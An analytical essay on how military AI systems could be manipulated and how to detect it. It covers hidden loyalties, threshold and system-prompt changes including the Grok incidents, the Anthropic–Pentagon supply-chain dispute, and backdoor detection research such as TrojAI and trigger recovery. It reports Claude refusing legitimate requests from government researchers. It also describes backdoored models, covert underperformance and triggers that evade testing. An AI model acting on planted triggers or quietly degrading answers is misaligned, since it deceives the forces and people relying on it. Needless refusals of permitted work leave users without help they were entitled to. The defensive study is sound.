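The other 90% wouldn't necessarily stand aside. Human units might, for the reasons Singh gives, but machines would do whatever their designers had chosen for a crisis in which the chain of command is disputed. Designers could make them stand down when it is unclear who is in charge. A leader then couldn't easily turn them against parliament, but they also wouldn't stop a small disloyal force. Machines designed to defend the constitution on their own judgement could stop it, but somebody would have to trust armed machines to decide who is breaking the law, a responsibility Forethought expects many people to be reluctant to give them.

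Buying from several suppliers would make a secret coup harder. Banerjee points out that a loyalty planted at one company is unlikely to exist at another, since a single plotter would need access to both. If four suppliers each provided a quarter of the machines, the other three quarters of the force could oppose the machines from one disloyal supplier, but only if they were able and permitted to act. Banerjee also thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead of the rest, which might force an army to choose between having several suppliers and having the best equipment. Using several suppliers does not protect against open loyalty if the same leader sets the rules for all of them.

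The phrase "a few battalions" may also overstate the historical evidence. Most successful coups took place in states with weak institutions, and Davidson agrees that mature democracies have been robust against military coups. He is more worried about elected leaders who remove the limits on their power step by step, as he says happened in Venezuela. Such a leader wouldn't need machines with a secret loyalty, because he could openly demand obedient ones and dismiss the officials who objected.

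### Whether a loyalty would survive testing

The secret version also depends on armed forces testing their robots and finding nothing. Forethought conceded in 2025 that AI deception was still "basic and easy to discover", and that it would be very difficult to put a loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. Its argument depends on models later getting better at hiding their aims, and on AI research becoming so automated that few people are left to notice. Forethought accepts that detection will improve too, but worries that the company with the strongest AI might be the only one able to inspect its own products.

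The demonstrations that Kwon and colleagues cite make the phrase "easy to discover" partly out of date, at least for narrow loyalties and auditors who can only ask questions. But for a coup, the loyalty would also have to survive years of updates, exercises and repairs in thousands of machines, and then work the first time. A general planning an ordinary coup can sound out his colleagues one at a time, but an executive with secretly loyal robots can't be confident that the loyalty still works unless he rehearses, which risks exposure. Banerjee similarly points out that an attacker will usually want some way to check that the loyalty took hold, and that defenders might find the same check.

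Open loyalty to a commander-in-chief doesn't have to escape detection in testing. An inspector could discover it by asking the supplier what the robots do when the commander-in-chief's orders conflict with the law, and the supplier might answer truthfully. But the person with the authority to reject the design may be the one who asked for it.

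## Changing settings, instructions and supplier control after deployment

Even if a force trains its classifier on correct labels, tests it on recent images and finds no hidden trigger, somebody can still change whom it reports as a target after deployment, without altering the training data. The system's behavior also depends on its settings, any written instructions it runs with, and whether the supplier replaces the model or stops providing it.

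### Lowering the threshold

At a threshold of 0.80, the classifier in the invented district flags 95% of the military vehicles and 2% of the civilian ones. If someone lowers the threshold to 0.55, it flags 99% of the military vehicles and 10% of the civilian ones.

| | Old threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles flagged | 2,850 | 2,970 |
| Military vehicles missed | 150 | 30 |
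| Civilian vehicles flagged | 140 | 700 |
| All flags | 2,990 | 3,670 |

precision = 2,970 ÷ (2,970 + 700) ≈ 80.9%

Nearly one flag in five now marks a civilian vehicle, where it used to be one in 21. The additional flags are much worse than that average. There are 680 of them, and only 120 mark military vehicles:

120 ÷ 680 ≈ 17.6%

A commander who expects an armoured attack might reasonably accept this if missing 150 vehicles could lose him the town and he has people to check the flags. But analysts who had five minutes to check each of 2,990 flags now have just over four minutes for each of 3,670.

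The same setting produces far more false flags for each correct one where military vehicles are rare. After the army left the district, only 100 of the 10,000 vehicles there were military. With the lower threshold, the classifier would flag 99 military vehicles and 990 civilian ones, so only one flag in 11 would be correct.

### Why a changed number can leave less trace than an order

If a commander orders an officer to strike doubtful vehicles, the officer can refuse the order, report it or testify about it later. If the commander instead has someone lower the threshold for labelling a vehicle as military, the officer only sees a longer list of "military vehicles". The technician who enters the new number knows about the change, but the request sounds routine because commanders also adjust thresholds for good reasons, such as fog or a new camera.

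Some software stores only the current value, so anyone who resets the threshold to 0.80 after the operation also erases the evidence of the change. Better software logs every change with the time and the account that made it, and this log is more reliable than people's memories of a spoken order. But an entry showing that 0.80 became 0.55 doesn't show why the value was changed or whether anyone told the officers who approve strikes. If several technicians share the account, it doesn't show who made the change either.

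The number of flags also rises by 23%, which staff monitoring the system could notice. Heavier traffic could cause the same rise, so they would also have to check the setting.

A lower threshold isn't manipulation if the people who rely on the system know about it, as the officers who described Lavender's did.

### Target classes and areas of use

A classifier may recognise tanks, lorries and pickups as separate classes, and a list may set which of them it reports as targets. Adding "lorry" to the list takes one line. The classifier still recognises lorries as well as it did in testing, but if the testers only measured how well it distinguishes tanks from everything else, their results don't show whether the lorries it reports are military.

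Someone can also enlarge the area in which the system operates. Suppose a force uses the classifier in the original district, where its precision is 95.3%, and then extends it to a second one with as few military vehicles as the first had after the army left. Precision there is only 32.4%, but across both districts it is:

(2,850 + 95) ÷ (2,990 + 293) ≈ 89.7%

A commander who sees only the combined figure would think performance had slipped a little.

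### Standing instructions and the change to Grok

The software running a language model usually adds standing instructions, called a system prompt, to every request, and users often can't see them. Suppose a model summarises the intelligence on proposed targets, and someone adds a line telling it to leave out reports more than 30 days old. If the only report of a clinic in the building is six weeks old, the planner will never read about the clinic, even though the new line looks like a way to keep summaries current. Testers who approved the model with the earlier instructions would have seen the report in its summaries.

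A civilian case shows how easily one person can change a deployed AI system's instructions. On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions at about 3:15 that morning, telling it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The change bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a team to monitor the bot's answers 24 hours a day. It didn't publicly name the person responsible.

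People noticed within hours because the answers were so out of place. A change three months earlier was subtler, and users found it because they could get Grok to show its instructions. These included a line telling it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the line without approval. An analyst using a model on a classified network might have no way to see its instructions, and an instruction that affected only summaries of certain buildings would produce nothing as odd as comments about South Africa in reply to a question about baseball.

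### Updates and withdrawal of service

A supplier can change a system's behaviour by replacing the model, even if the new one is better on average. A threshold chosen for one model's scores may not suit another's. If the updated classifier gives generally higher scores, a delivery van that used to score 0.75 might now score 0.82. The force leaves its threshold at 0.80, as its rules require, and the van appears on the target list. A supplier could cause this deliberately or by accident, without anyone in the force changing a setting. The force would need to test the new version and set the threshold again.

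How quickly a supplier can change a deployed model depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the supplier's own servers, the supplier can replace it overnight. If the force keeps a copy on its own network, the supplier can only offer a new version and wait for the force to install it.

Suppliers can also stop providing a service. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after journalists reported that Unit 8200 was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft announced the decision, so it wasn't manipulation, and the ministry could look for another supplier. A supplier that secretly made a service less accurate for one customer would be manipulating the service, and the customer might keep relying on it for months.

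### The dispute over Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon accused Anthropic of being a supplier that might manipulate Claude after deployment. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 they have had their own version, Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms allowed work such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. With those terms in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

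That autumn, while the two sides were discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 then required an "any lawful use" term in every AI services contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address.

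Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

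The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with it. The US and Israeli campaign against Iran began a day later. On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under two statutes, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

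### The Pentagon's claim and Anthropic's answer

The government defended the designation in a court filing on 17 March. According to an AFP report in Dawn, the government told the court that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or "preemptively alter the behavior of its model" before or during military operations if the company felt its red lines were being crossed. Such a change would be manipulation in the strict sense if the company hid it from the forces relying on Claude.

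Anthropic answered that it couldn't interfere with a deployed model. Its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said in a declaration that once Anthropic delivers the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, the company can't alter it, shut it down or see what users type. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The model doesn't change on its own. To change its behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies would test before the Pentagon approved it.

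Ramasamy works for Anthropic, but the Pentagon didn't dispute his account. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, had warned on 17 March that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions of Claude. Government lawyers later wrote that access after deployment was "not DoW's true concern", and that Anthropic could "surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance".

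So on these networks, the supplier influences the model mostly before delivery, by deciding how to train each version and whether to offer another. This arrangement is specific to Claude on military systems, and a supplier that runs a model on its own servers keeps much more control.

### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The designation before her rested on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. She read this as covering covert acts, not open disagreement over contract terms. She wrote that the government had no articulable basis for suspecting that Anthropic would sabotage its model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model. The remaining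 justification was a loss of trust, which the Pentagon blamed largely on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Lin also found that officials had skipped steps the law required. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, provided the assessment instead and dated it 2 March, after Hegseth had announced the result. Nothing in the record showed that officials had considered milder measures.

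The government's behaviour made its fears harder to believe. Three days before he declared Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security. Michael emailed Amodei the day after Hegseth signed the designation, writing that "we are very close here" on a new contract. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand.

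She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and said that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

She noted that the Pentagon tests each model before use, and that the government had offered no evidence that these tests would miss a weakness Anthropic had introduced. The government lost on technical risk partly for lack of that evidence, so the ruling doesn't establish that testing is good enough. Research on planted behaviours suggests that tests can miss them, and the *Sleeper Agents* experiment showed that safety training can fail to remove them.

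### The appeals court's ruling

On 25 September the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one (No. 26-1049). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which refers to the risk that "any person", rather than an adversary, may sabotage or manipulate a system. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the majority required only that Hegseth's determination be reasonable and did not require proof of bad intent.

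The majority found the determination reasonable because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges noted these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested. In 2025, for instance, the ordinary commercial version refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths.

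The D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain operations even if the company had no access to the model after deployment, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the court also pointed out that Anthropic could in theory push updates. Under the arrangement Ramasamy described, the Pentagon would still have to approve a new version.

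The judges also relied on a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Lin had given much less weight to what appears to be the same episode. In her account, an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude while talking to a software vendor, and the record didn't show why. She also said Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

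The majority also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. It treated the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedure beforehand as harmless. Katsas wrote that the decision on how to balance the risks belonged to the president and the secretary of war.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because, according to Steptoe, she read FASCSA as requiring the same malicious intent as the other statute. She would not have allowed the Pentagon to use FASCSA against Anthropic. The statute's wording gives her reading some support, because "sabotage" is hard to commit without meaning to. The majority can point to Congress's choice of "any person" in 2018, where the older statute said "an adversary".

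### How the rulings fit together

The two rulings are compatible in how they read the statutes. The D.C. Circuit held that FASCSA doesn't require a bad motive, but it didn't dispute Lin's view that § 3252 requires one or that Anthropic had none.

The two rulings are much harder to reconcile on free speech, because the courts worked from largely the same facts and reached opposite conclusions about why the government acted. One difference is that Lin was also judging Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, which went well beyond military procurement. A court could find those measures retaliatory and still accept a narrower exclusion under FASCSA. But Lin found the formal § 3252 designation retaliatory too, and Hegseth signed it on the same day as the FASCSA designation that the appeals court upheld.

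In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts. Lin's permanent injunction covers the § 3252 designation, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the FASCSA order as in force. The article also warns that the government could use the same power against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with what the military wants to do.

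Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

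### The best case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander has to know before an operation what his equipment will do, and it holds even if Anthropic isn't malicious. If a model might refuse a lawful task because of how its supplier trained it, he can't plan for the refusal and may discover it only during the operation. He can't find the restrictions by inspecting the model's internal numbers, and tests cover only the situations that testers thought of. Michael also said that in December 2025 Anthropic proposed that the Pentagon call the company for permission whenever it wanted an exception to a red line. If that is accurate, it would have involved a private company in military decisions, possibly with missiles on the way. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little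 weight to this kind of uncertainty. Voters also have no say over who runs Anthropic, though they can remove a president.

Anthropic can reply that all this justifies buying from another supplier, which it offered to help the Pentagon do, but doesn't justify calling the company a threat. A supplier planning to sabotage the military would have little reason to announce its objections and lose the contract. It would sign the "any lawful use" clause and tamper with the model in secret. The government's fear of poisoned models applies just as much to suppliers who signed, and the clause gives no protection against them. Anthropic also knows better than its customers where Claude fails, and a military should want to hear from a supplier who thinks its product isn't safe for a particular use.

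The Pentagon is right that training can limit what a model does long after the supplier stops controlling it, and that the military needs to know those limits. But its evidence that Anthropic would secretly alter Claude was very weak. The appeals court's ruling didn't depend on that evidence, because the majority treated unreliability as enough.

### Whether a published restriction can be a hidden agenda

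Anthropic's two restrictions were in its contract terms, and the Pentagon knew about them when it bought Claude. A restriction the customer knows about can't be a secret loyalty, even if it serves the supplier's values rather than the customer's. The restrictions also didn't change the model. Lin described the usage policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

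The refusals Anthropic trains into Claude are different, because they do affect behaviour and no contract can list every request the model will refuse. The researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention presumably didn't expect their questions to be refused. Nothing in the court record suggests that anyone at Anthropic intended this, but a dishonest supplier could publish two restrictions and train in a third without disclosing it. If a user then noticed odd behaviour, the supplier could blame the published restrictions.

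When a model openly refuses a task, the user knows to look elsewhere. A model that accepted the task and deliberately did it badly, for example by leaving the best route out of a supply plan, would be much more dangerous. A force could ask a supplier to declare every kind of task its model will refuse and to confirm that the model never degrades an answer without telling the user. Investigators could then compare the model's behaviour with the declaration, though any differences would still need explaining.

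Disclosure also has to reach the people who use the system. The Pentagon's lawyers knew Anthropic's terms, but an analyst using Claude inside another company's software may never have seen them.

Under the appeals court's reading of FASCSA, a supplier that openly limits how its product is used can receive the same label as one that secretly sabotages it. CCIA, a technology trade association, calls the decision troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and says it creates uncertainty for contractors. The decision may lead suppliers to hide their doubts about a military use, which would leave the Pentagon knowing less about what it buys. The Pentagon could reduce that risk by treating a declared limit as a reason to choose another product and using the label only for concealment.

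### Whether removing a supplier's limits helps a dishonest user

Officials, as well as suppliers, might manipulate a system. Suppose an official wants to use a language model to pass targets to armed drones without human approval, while telling his superiors that analysts check each target. This would also have breached Anthropic's old contract terms, and a lawyer or a contractor's engineer might have objected on that ground. Under an "any lawful use" clause, they would have to argue that the use was unlawful, which is harder when much of the relevant information is secret.

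Still, the old terms were a weak safeguard. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it depended on the Pentagon's honesty or on somebody reporting a breach. The clause doesn't permit anything illegal, and it doesn't change what the model can technically do. Removing the contractual limits therefore makes this kind of manipulation only slightly easier.

Removing the refusals that developers train into a model could matter more. If the official asked for a record saying that analysts had checked targets they never saw, a model trained to refuse deception might decline, and the refusal could alert others working on the system. A model trained to follow every instruction would write the record. But an honest commander with ten minutes to move his troops also wants a model that complies, and a company he can't hold to account chose the refusals that get in his way. Refusals also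 wouldn't stop anyone from lowering the threshold on an image classifier, which can't refuse a change to its settings.

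## Detecting manipulation in data and models

Investigators can use a change log to see that somebody lowered a threshold, but they have to examine the data and the model directly to find false labels or hidden triggers.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent relabelling | A sample of the data and fresh annotators | The labels on which old and new annotators disagree | False labels | Images that someone left out |
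| Comparing error rates | Test results with correct labels, split by group, place or time | An error rate for each | Slants and gaps in the data | Differences nobody thought to look for |
| Matched cases | Pairs of inputs that differ in one respect | The pairs where the model's answer changes | Favouritism towards a party the testers chose | Loyalty to anyone else |
| Inspecting internals | The model's weights, often with other models for comparison | A suspicion score or a possible trigger | Some backdoors | Backdoors unlike those the method was built for |

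### Relabelling a sample

Investigators draw images at random from the training and test sets and have people outside the original team label them again without seeing the existing labels. They then examine the images where the new labels differ from the old ones. This would expose relief lorries that someone had labelled as military, provided the sample contained enough of them.

Some disagreement is normal, because images are blurred and annotators get tired. Suppose two honest teams would disagree on 3% of images, and someone has falsified 100 labels in a collection of 10,000. A random sample of 500 would contain about 15 honest disagreements and five false labels. A total of 20 isn't suspicious, since two honest teams would disagree on 20 or more images in about one sample in eight.

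The pattern of disagreements with the original labels is more useful than the total. Honest mistakes usually run in both directions, with some civilian vehicles marked as military and some military ones as civilian. If five of the 20 disagreements involve the same type of lorry, and the original label is "military" every time, investigators can draw a second sample of only that type. They can also begin by checking labels that somebody changed after the first round of annotation, because manipulation is more likely there.

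The new annotators need their own definition of a target, approved by a lawyer, or they will repeat any fault in the original instructions. Some labels also depend on more than the image. To relabel a person whom a system scored using phone records, investigators would have to recheck the intelligence that first identified him as a fighter.

To find missing images, investigators have to compare the collection with what the system will encounter, for example by counting the types of vehicle on the district's roads. Relabelling can't reveal these gaps because it only checks images already in the collection.

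Sampling works badly for the text that language models learn from. Banerjee and Aarne point out that as datasets grow, small amounts of poisoned text become harder to find this way. In the experiment where 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, the largest model's training text was equivalent to about 155 million documents of the same size. Someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have had this chance of seeing even one poisoned document:

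10,000 × 250 ÷ 155,000,000 ≈ 1.6%

### Comparing error rates across groups and places

A classifier with a good average can be much worse in one place or for one group. Suppose testers with correct labels check 400 civilian vehicles in the east of a district and 400 in the west. The classifier wrongly flags eight in the east (2%) and 32 in the west (8%). To see whether luck could explain the gap, they divide it by the amount of variation they would expect if the true rate were the same in both places, which is 5% overall:

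z = (0.08 − 0.02) ÷ √(0.05 × 0.95 × (1/400 + 1/400)) ≈ 3.9

Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 10,000 comparisons, so something about the west is different. The cause could be dust on the roads, or somebody could have removed the western images of civilians from the training data. The test can't distinguish between these causes, but investigators can use the result to decide where to look.

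Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) applied the same calculation to a model that nobody had manipulated. They describe the work in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors. They trained an image model on a public collection of more than a million satellite pictures in about 60 categories, such as airports and hospitals, and it classified 67% of test pictures correctly. Its error rate on military facilities was markedly lower between 30 and 60 degrees east, a band that includes much of the Middle East, than in the rest of the world. This rate also differed sharply between pictures taken from 8:00 to 9:00 and those taken at other times.

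They describe this work as exploratory. They tried many time windows and map zones and reported the largest differences, which makes those differences look more unusual than they are. If a force compared 200 groups and investigated every gap that chance would produce only one time in 20, it should expect about ten false leads. It could repeat each suspicious comparison on new images before accusing anyone.

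Small groups are harder to test. If the test images include only 20 people in wheelchairs, the difference between missing two of them and missing four means very little, and the only remedy is to collect more images.

### Matched cases

A matched test changes only one thing in the input. For an image classifier, testers could take 1,000 pictures of armoured vehicles and make two copies of each, one with country A's marking on the side and one with country B's. For a language model, they could ask for the same supply plan twice, swapping the names of two contractors in the second request.

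Suppose the classifier gives the same answer for both copies of 950 pictures. In the other 50 pairs, it flags only the vehicle with A's marking 40 times and only the one with B's marking 10 times. If the marking made no difference, those 50 pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about once in 40,000 tests. Using pairs makes a bias easier to see because the weather, distance and camera are identical in both copies.

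Equal pairs are harder to make for a language model. One contractor may really own more lorries, so a model that prefers it might be right. Testers can give both companies the same prices and lorry numbers in the question, but the model may still draw on what it has learned about the real companies.

The bigger limitation is that testers have to guess whose interests the model might serve. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained language models of six sizes to write negatively about Elon Musk when a prompt concerned him, and to behave normally otherwise. The most successful versions did so in 55% to 100% of the relevant answers, depending on the model. A tester who suspected this would need only a few questions, because even at 55%, the chance that five answers in a row show nothing is 0.45⁵, or about 2%. But Hughes and colleagues call the attack invisible to any defender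 who doesn't already suspect which person it targets.

If a force doesn't know whom a model may be biased toward or against, it helps to test the model on a long list of names. Asking 20 questions about each of 500 leaders, companies and states produces 10,000 answers, which a computer can generate and sort fairly cheaply. This method can find a bias that appears whenever a name is mentioned, but tests that examined only a model's outputs have missed some narrow loyalties.

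### Why ordinary tests miss rare triggers

If a trigger appears in a fraction p of test scenes, the probability that n independent tests all miss it is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a certain painted marking appears, on average, in one test scene out of 10,000. After 10,000 tests, there is a 37% chance that the testers have never shown it to the system. That chance falls to 5% after 30,000 tests and to 1% after about 46,000. If the marking never appears in the test scenes, running more tests does not help.

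The tests also have to be independent. Ten thousand frames from a film of one road are much closer to one test than to ten thousand, because a marking absent from the first frame is probably absent from the rest.

Even when the trigger appears in a test, testers may not recognise the backdoor. The classifier in the invented district already misses 5% of military vehicles. If testers showed it 30,000 of them and three carried the marking, it would miss about 1,500 for ordinary reasons and three because of the backdoor. Those three would hardly change the overall score, so somebody would have to look through the misses and notice that three had the same marking.

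Testers are more likely to find a backdoor if they choose test scenes deliberately instead of drawing them at random. They might include every marking, camouflage pattern and signal panel that any army in the region uses. However, a person who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that nobody would think to test.

### Looking for a backdoor inside the model

A buyer who can't test every possible trigger can examine the model itself for backdoors. Developing ways to do this was the main aim of TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran for several years from 2020. The organisers focused on finished models because many buyers never see the training data. Research teams built detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran them on models the teams had not seen, some clean and some with a backdoor.

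The teams settled on two main approaches. The first, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. Developers train the detector on other models known to be clean or backdoored, so that it learns which patterns go with a backdoor. According to Reese and colleagues, weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when there are plenty of known examples. On large models, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to pick out from the rest of the weights.

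The other approach, trigger inversion, works backwards from the model's answers. A program alters pictures or text until it finds a small pattern that repeatedly pushes the model towards the same wrong answer. If a tiny patch makes the model label nearly every picture of a tank "civilian vehicle", the patch may well be a planted trigger. This approach takes far more computing, and it assumes that the trigger is small and always looks much the same. Trigger inversion was arguably TrojAI's most successful approach, especially as models grew.

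TrojAI's main score is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The programme had 24 detection rounds, and these results cover the 17 for which its report lists scores for trigger inversion.

| Task of the models under test | Rounds | Best score in each round | Lowest score listed |
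|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images, 2020–21 | 4 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.61 |
| Text tasks such as judging sentiment or answering questions, 2021–22 | 5 | 0.92–0.95 | 0.75 |
| Finding objects in images, 2022–23 | 2 | 0.93–0.96 | One team only |
| Classifying images, September 2022 | 1 | 0.86 | One team only |
| Steering an agent through a simulated world, 2023 | 2 | 1.00 | One team only |
| Spotting malicious Android apps, 2023 | 1 | 0.99 | One team only |
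| Spotting malicious network traffic, 2024 | 1 | 0.71 | One team only |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best detectors did well on most tasks, but the table includes only rounds in which the method worked acceptably, so it overstates the method's overall performance. Results also depended heavily on who built the detector, as the lowest scores show. In one image round in 2021, one team scored 0.93 and another, using the same general approach, scored 0.61.

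### False alarms

A detector can rank models well and still raise too many false alarms, because backdoors are presumably rare outside a competition. Suppose a force screens 1,000 models, ten of them backdoored. Its detector catches 90% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones:

precision = 9 ÷ (9 + 99) ≈ 8.3%

Eleven out of 12 alarms would be false. If half of the models had backdoors, as in one of TrojAI's training sets, nine out of 10 alarms would be correct.

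TrojAI's testers found that different teams' detectors often raised false alarms on the same clean models. In most of the first 12 rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. The worst round had 36 such models out of 252. Checking with a second team's detector would therefore not have cleared all of them.

Training can leave weaknesses that resemble backdoors even when nobody has tampered with it. Reese and colleagues imagine a model that learns from satellite pictures to associate playing fields with schools. It might then classify a military base with a football pitch as a school, and an enemy who discovered this could build a pitch to hide a base. The force would still want to fix such a weakness.

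To compare natural weaknesses with planted ones, the testers searched for small patches that would make street-sign classifiers fail. Patches unrelated to a planted trigger never worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. The testers concluded that natural weaknesses and planted triggers are different in kind, and that the natural ones hadn't distorted the programme's scores. A pattern that almost never fails is therefore better evidence of a planted backdoor than one that works only some of the time.

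The clean models that detectors misjudged also tended to have had more adversarial training, which is training on misleading inputs to make a model more robust. A force that trains its classifiers this way may therefore get more false alarms about them.

### What failed to transfer

Detectors often did badly on models unlike those their teams had prepared for. The testers took detectors from three image-classification rounds held between August 2020 and February 2021 and ran each on the models from the other two rounds. One team's detector did well in the second round but poorly on the other two, and no detector built for the second round worked well on the third. One group's later detectors handled the earlier rounds better, so teams could learn to generalise, but all of these models did the same kind of task. When the programme moved from images to text, teams had to do significant work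 to adapt.

Small changes to a model's training also mattered, such as a different learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. A force will rarely know these details about a model it has bought.

Detectors could also fail when a trigger worked less reliably. In one question-answering round, replacing the usual backdoored models with ones whose triggers were less reliable lowered the typical score by less than 0.05. Some scores fell much further in the language-model round. Four detectors had perfect scores on the original models, but on a small set of models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, the lowest score was roughly what guessing would achieve.

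The perfect scores are weak evidence about detecting backdoors in language models generally, because each trigger and planted response in that round was a fixed piece of text. NIST had also made the models by training existing ones further, and the testers say that comparing a model with its original makes a backdoor significantly easier to find. Reese and colleagues describe the security of today's large language models as an unsolved problem.

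Combining detectors helped. In the two rounds where testers tried it, a combination of detectors from several teams beat every combination from a single team. A buyer with only one supplier of detectors would lose that advantage.

### Recovering the trigger

TrojAI's detectors only had to judge whether a model had a backdoor. An investigator also wants to know the trigger, because it shows when the model will fail and may point to whoever planted it. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored language models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to see whether a defender could find the trigger in realistic conditions. Their defender has the model's weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model and can't be sure there is a backdoor.

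The simplest method worked best. The researchers took about 24,000 tokens from the model's vocabulary, added each one in turn to about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the misbehaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. More elaborate methods, which adjust a piece of text step by step until the model misbehaves, never recovered the trigger. They produced jailbreaks instead, which are texts that get a model to drop its safeguards whether or not the model has a backdoor.

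These conditions were easier than those an investigator would face. The researchers had included the planted trigger in the list of candidates and tried each candidate in the position where the trigger had appeared during training. The search also grows very quickly with the length of the trigger. Testing 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts requires 3.6 million answers from each model, and testing every pair of those tokens would require about 86 billion.

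Many candidates were false leads. In one model meant to sort prompts into safe and unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the verdict, so the trigger's first-place ranking meant little. In another case the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues then measured how strongly the model's normal behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request, depended on its weights when each candidate was present. Planted triggers weakened that dependence much more than most jailbreaks did. Discarding candidates that weakened it by less than a fifth removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

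A defender may also activate a backdoor without guessing its exact trigger. One backdoor that the researchers had tied to various names for Joe Biden also responded to other prominent American politicians in up to 97% of tests. Other signs of tampering don't involve the trigger. Some backdoored models were unusually easy to jailbreak, and some scored up to 10% higher or lower on a test of truthfulness than clean models with otherwise similar training. The difference in truthfulness scores is of limited use, though, because the defender in this study has no clean model to compare with.

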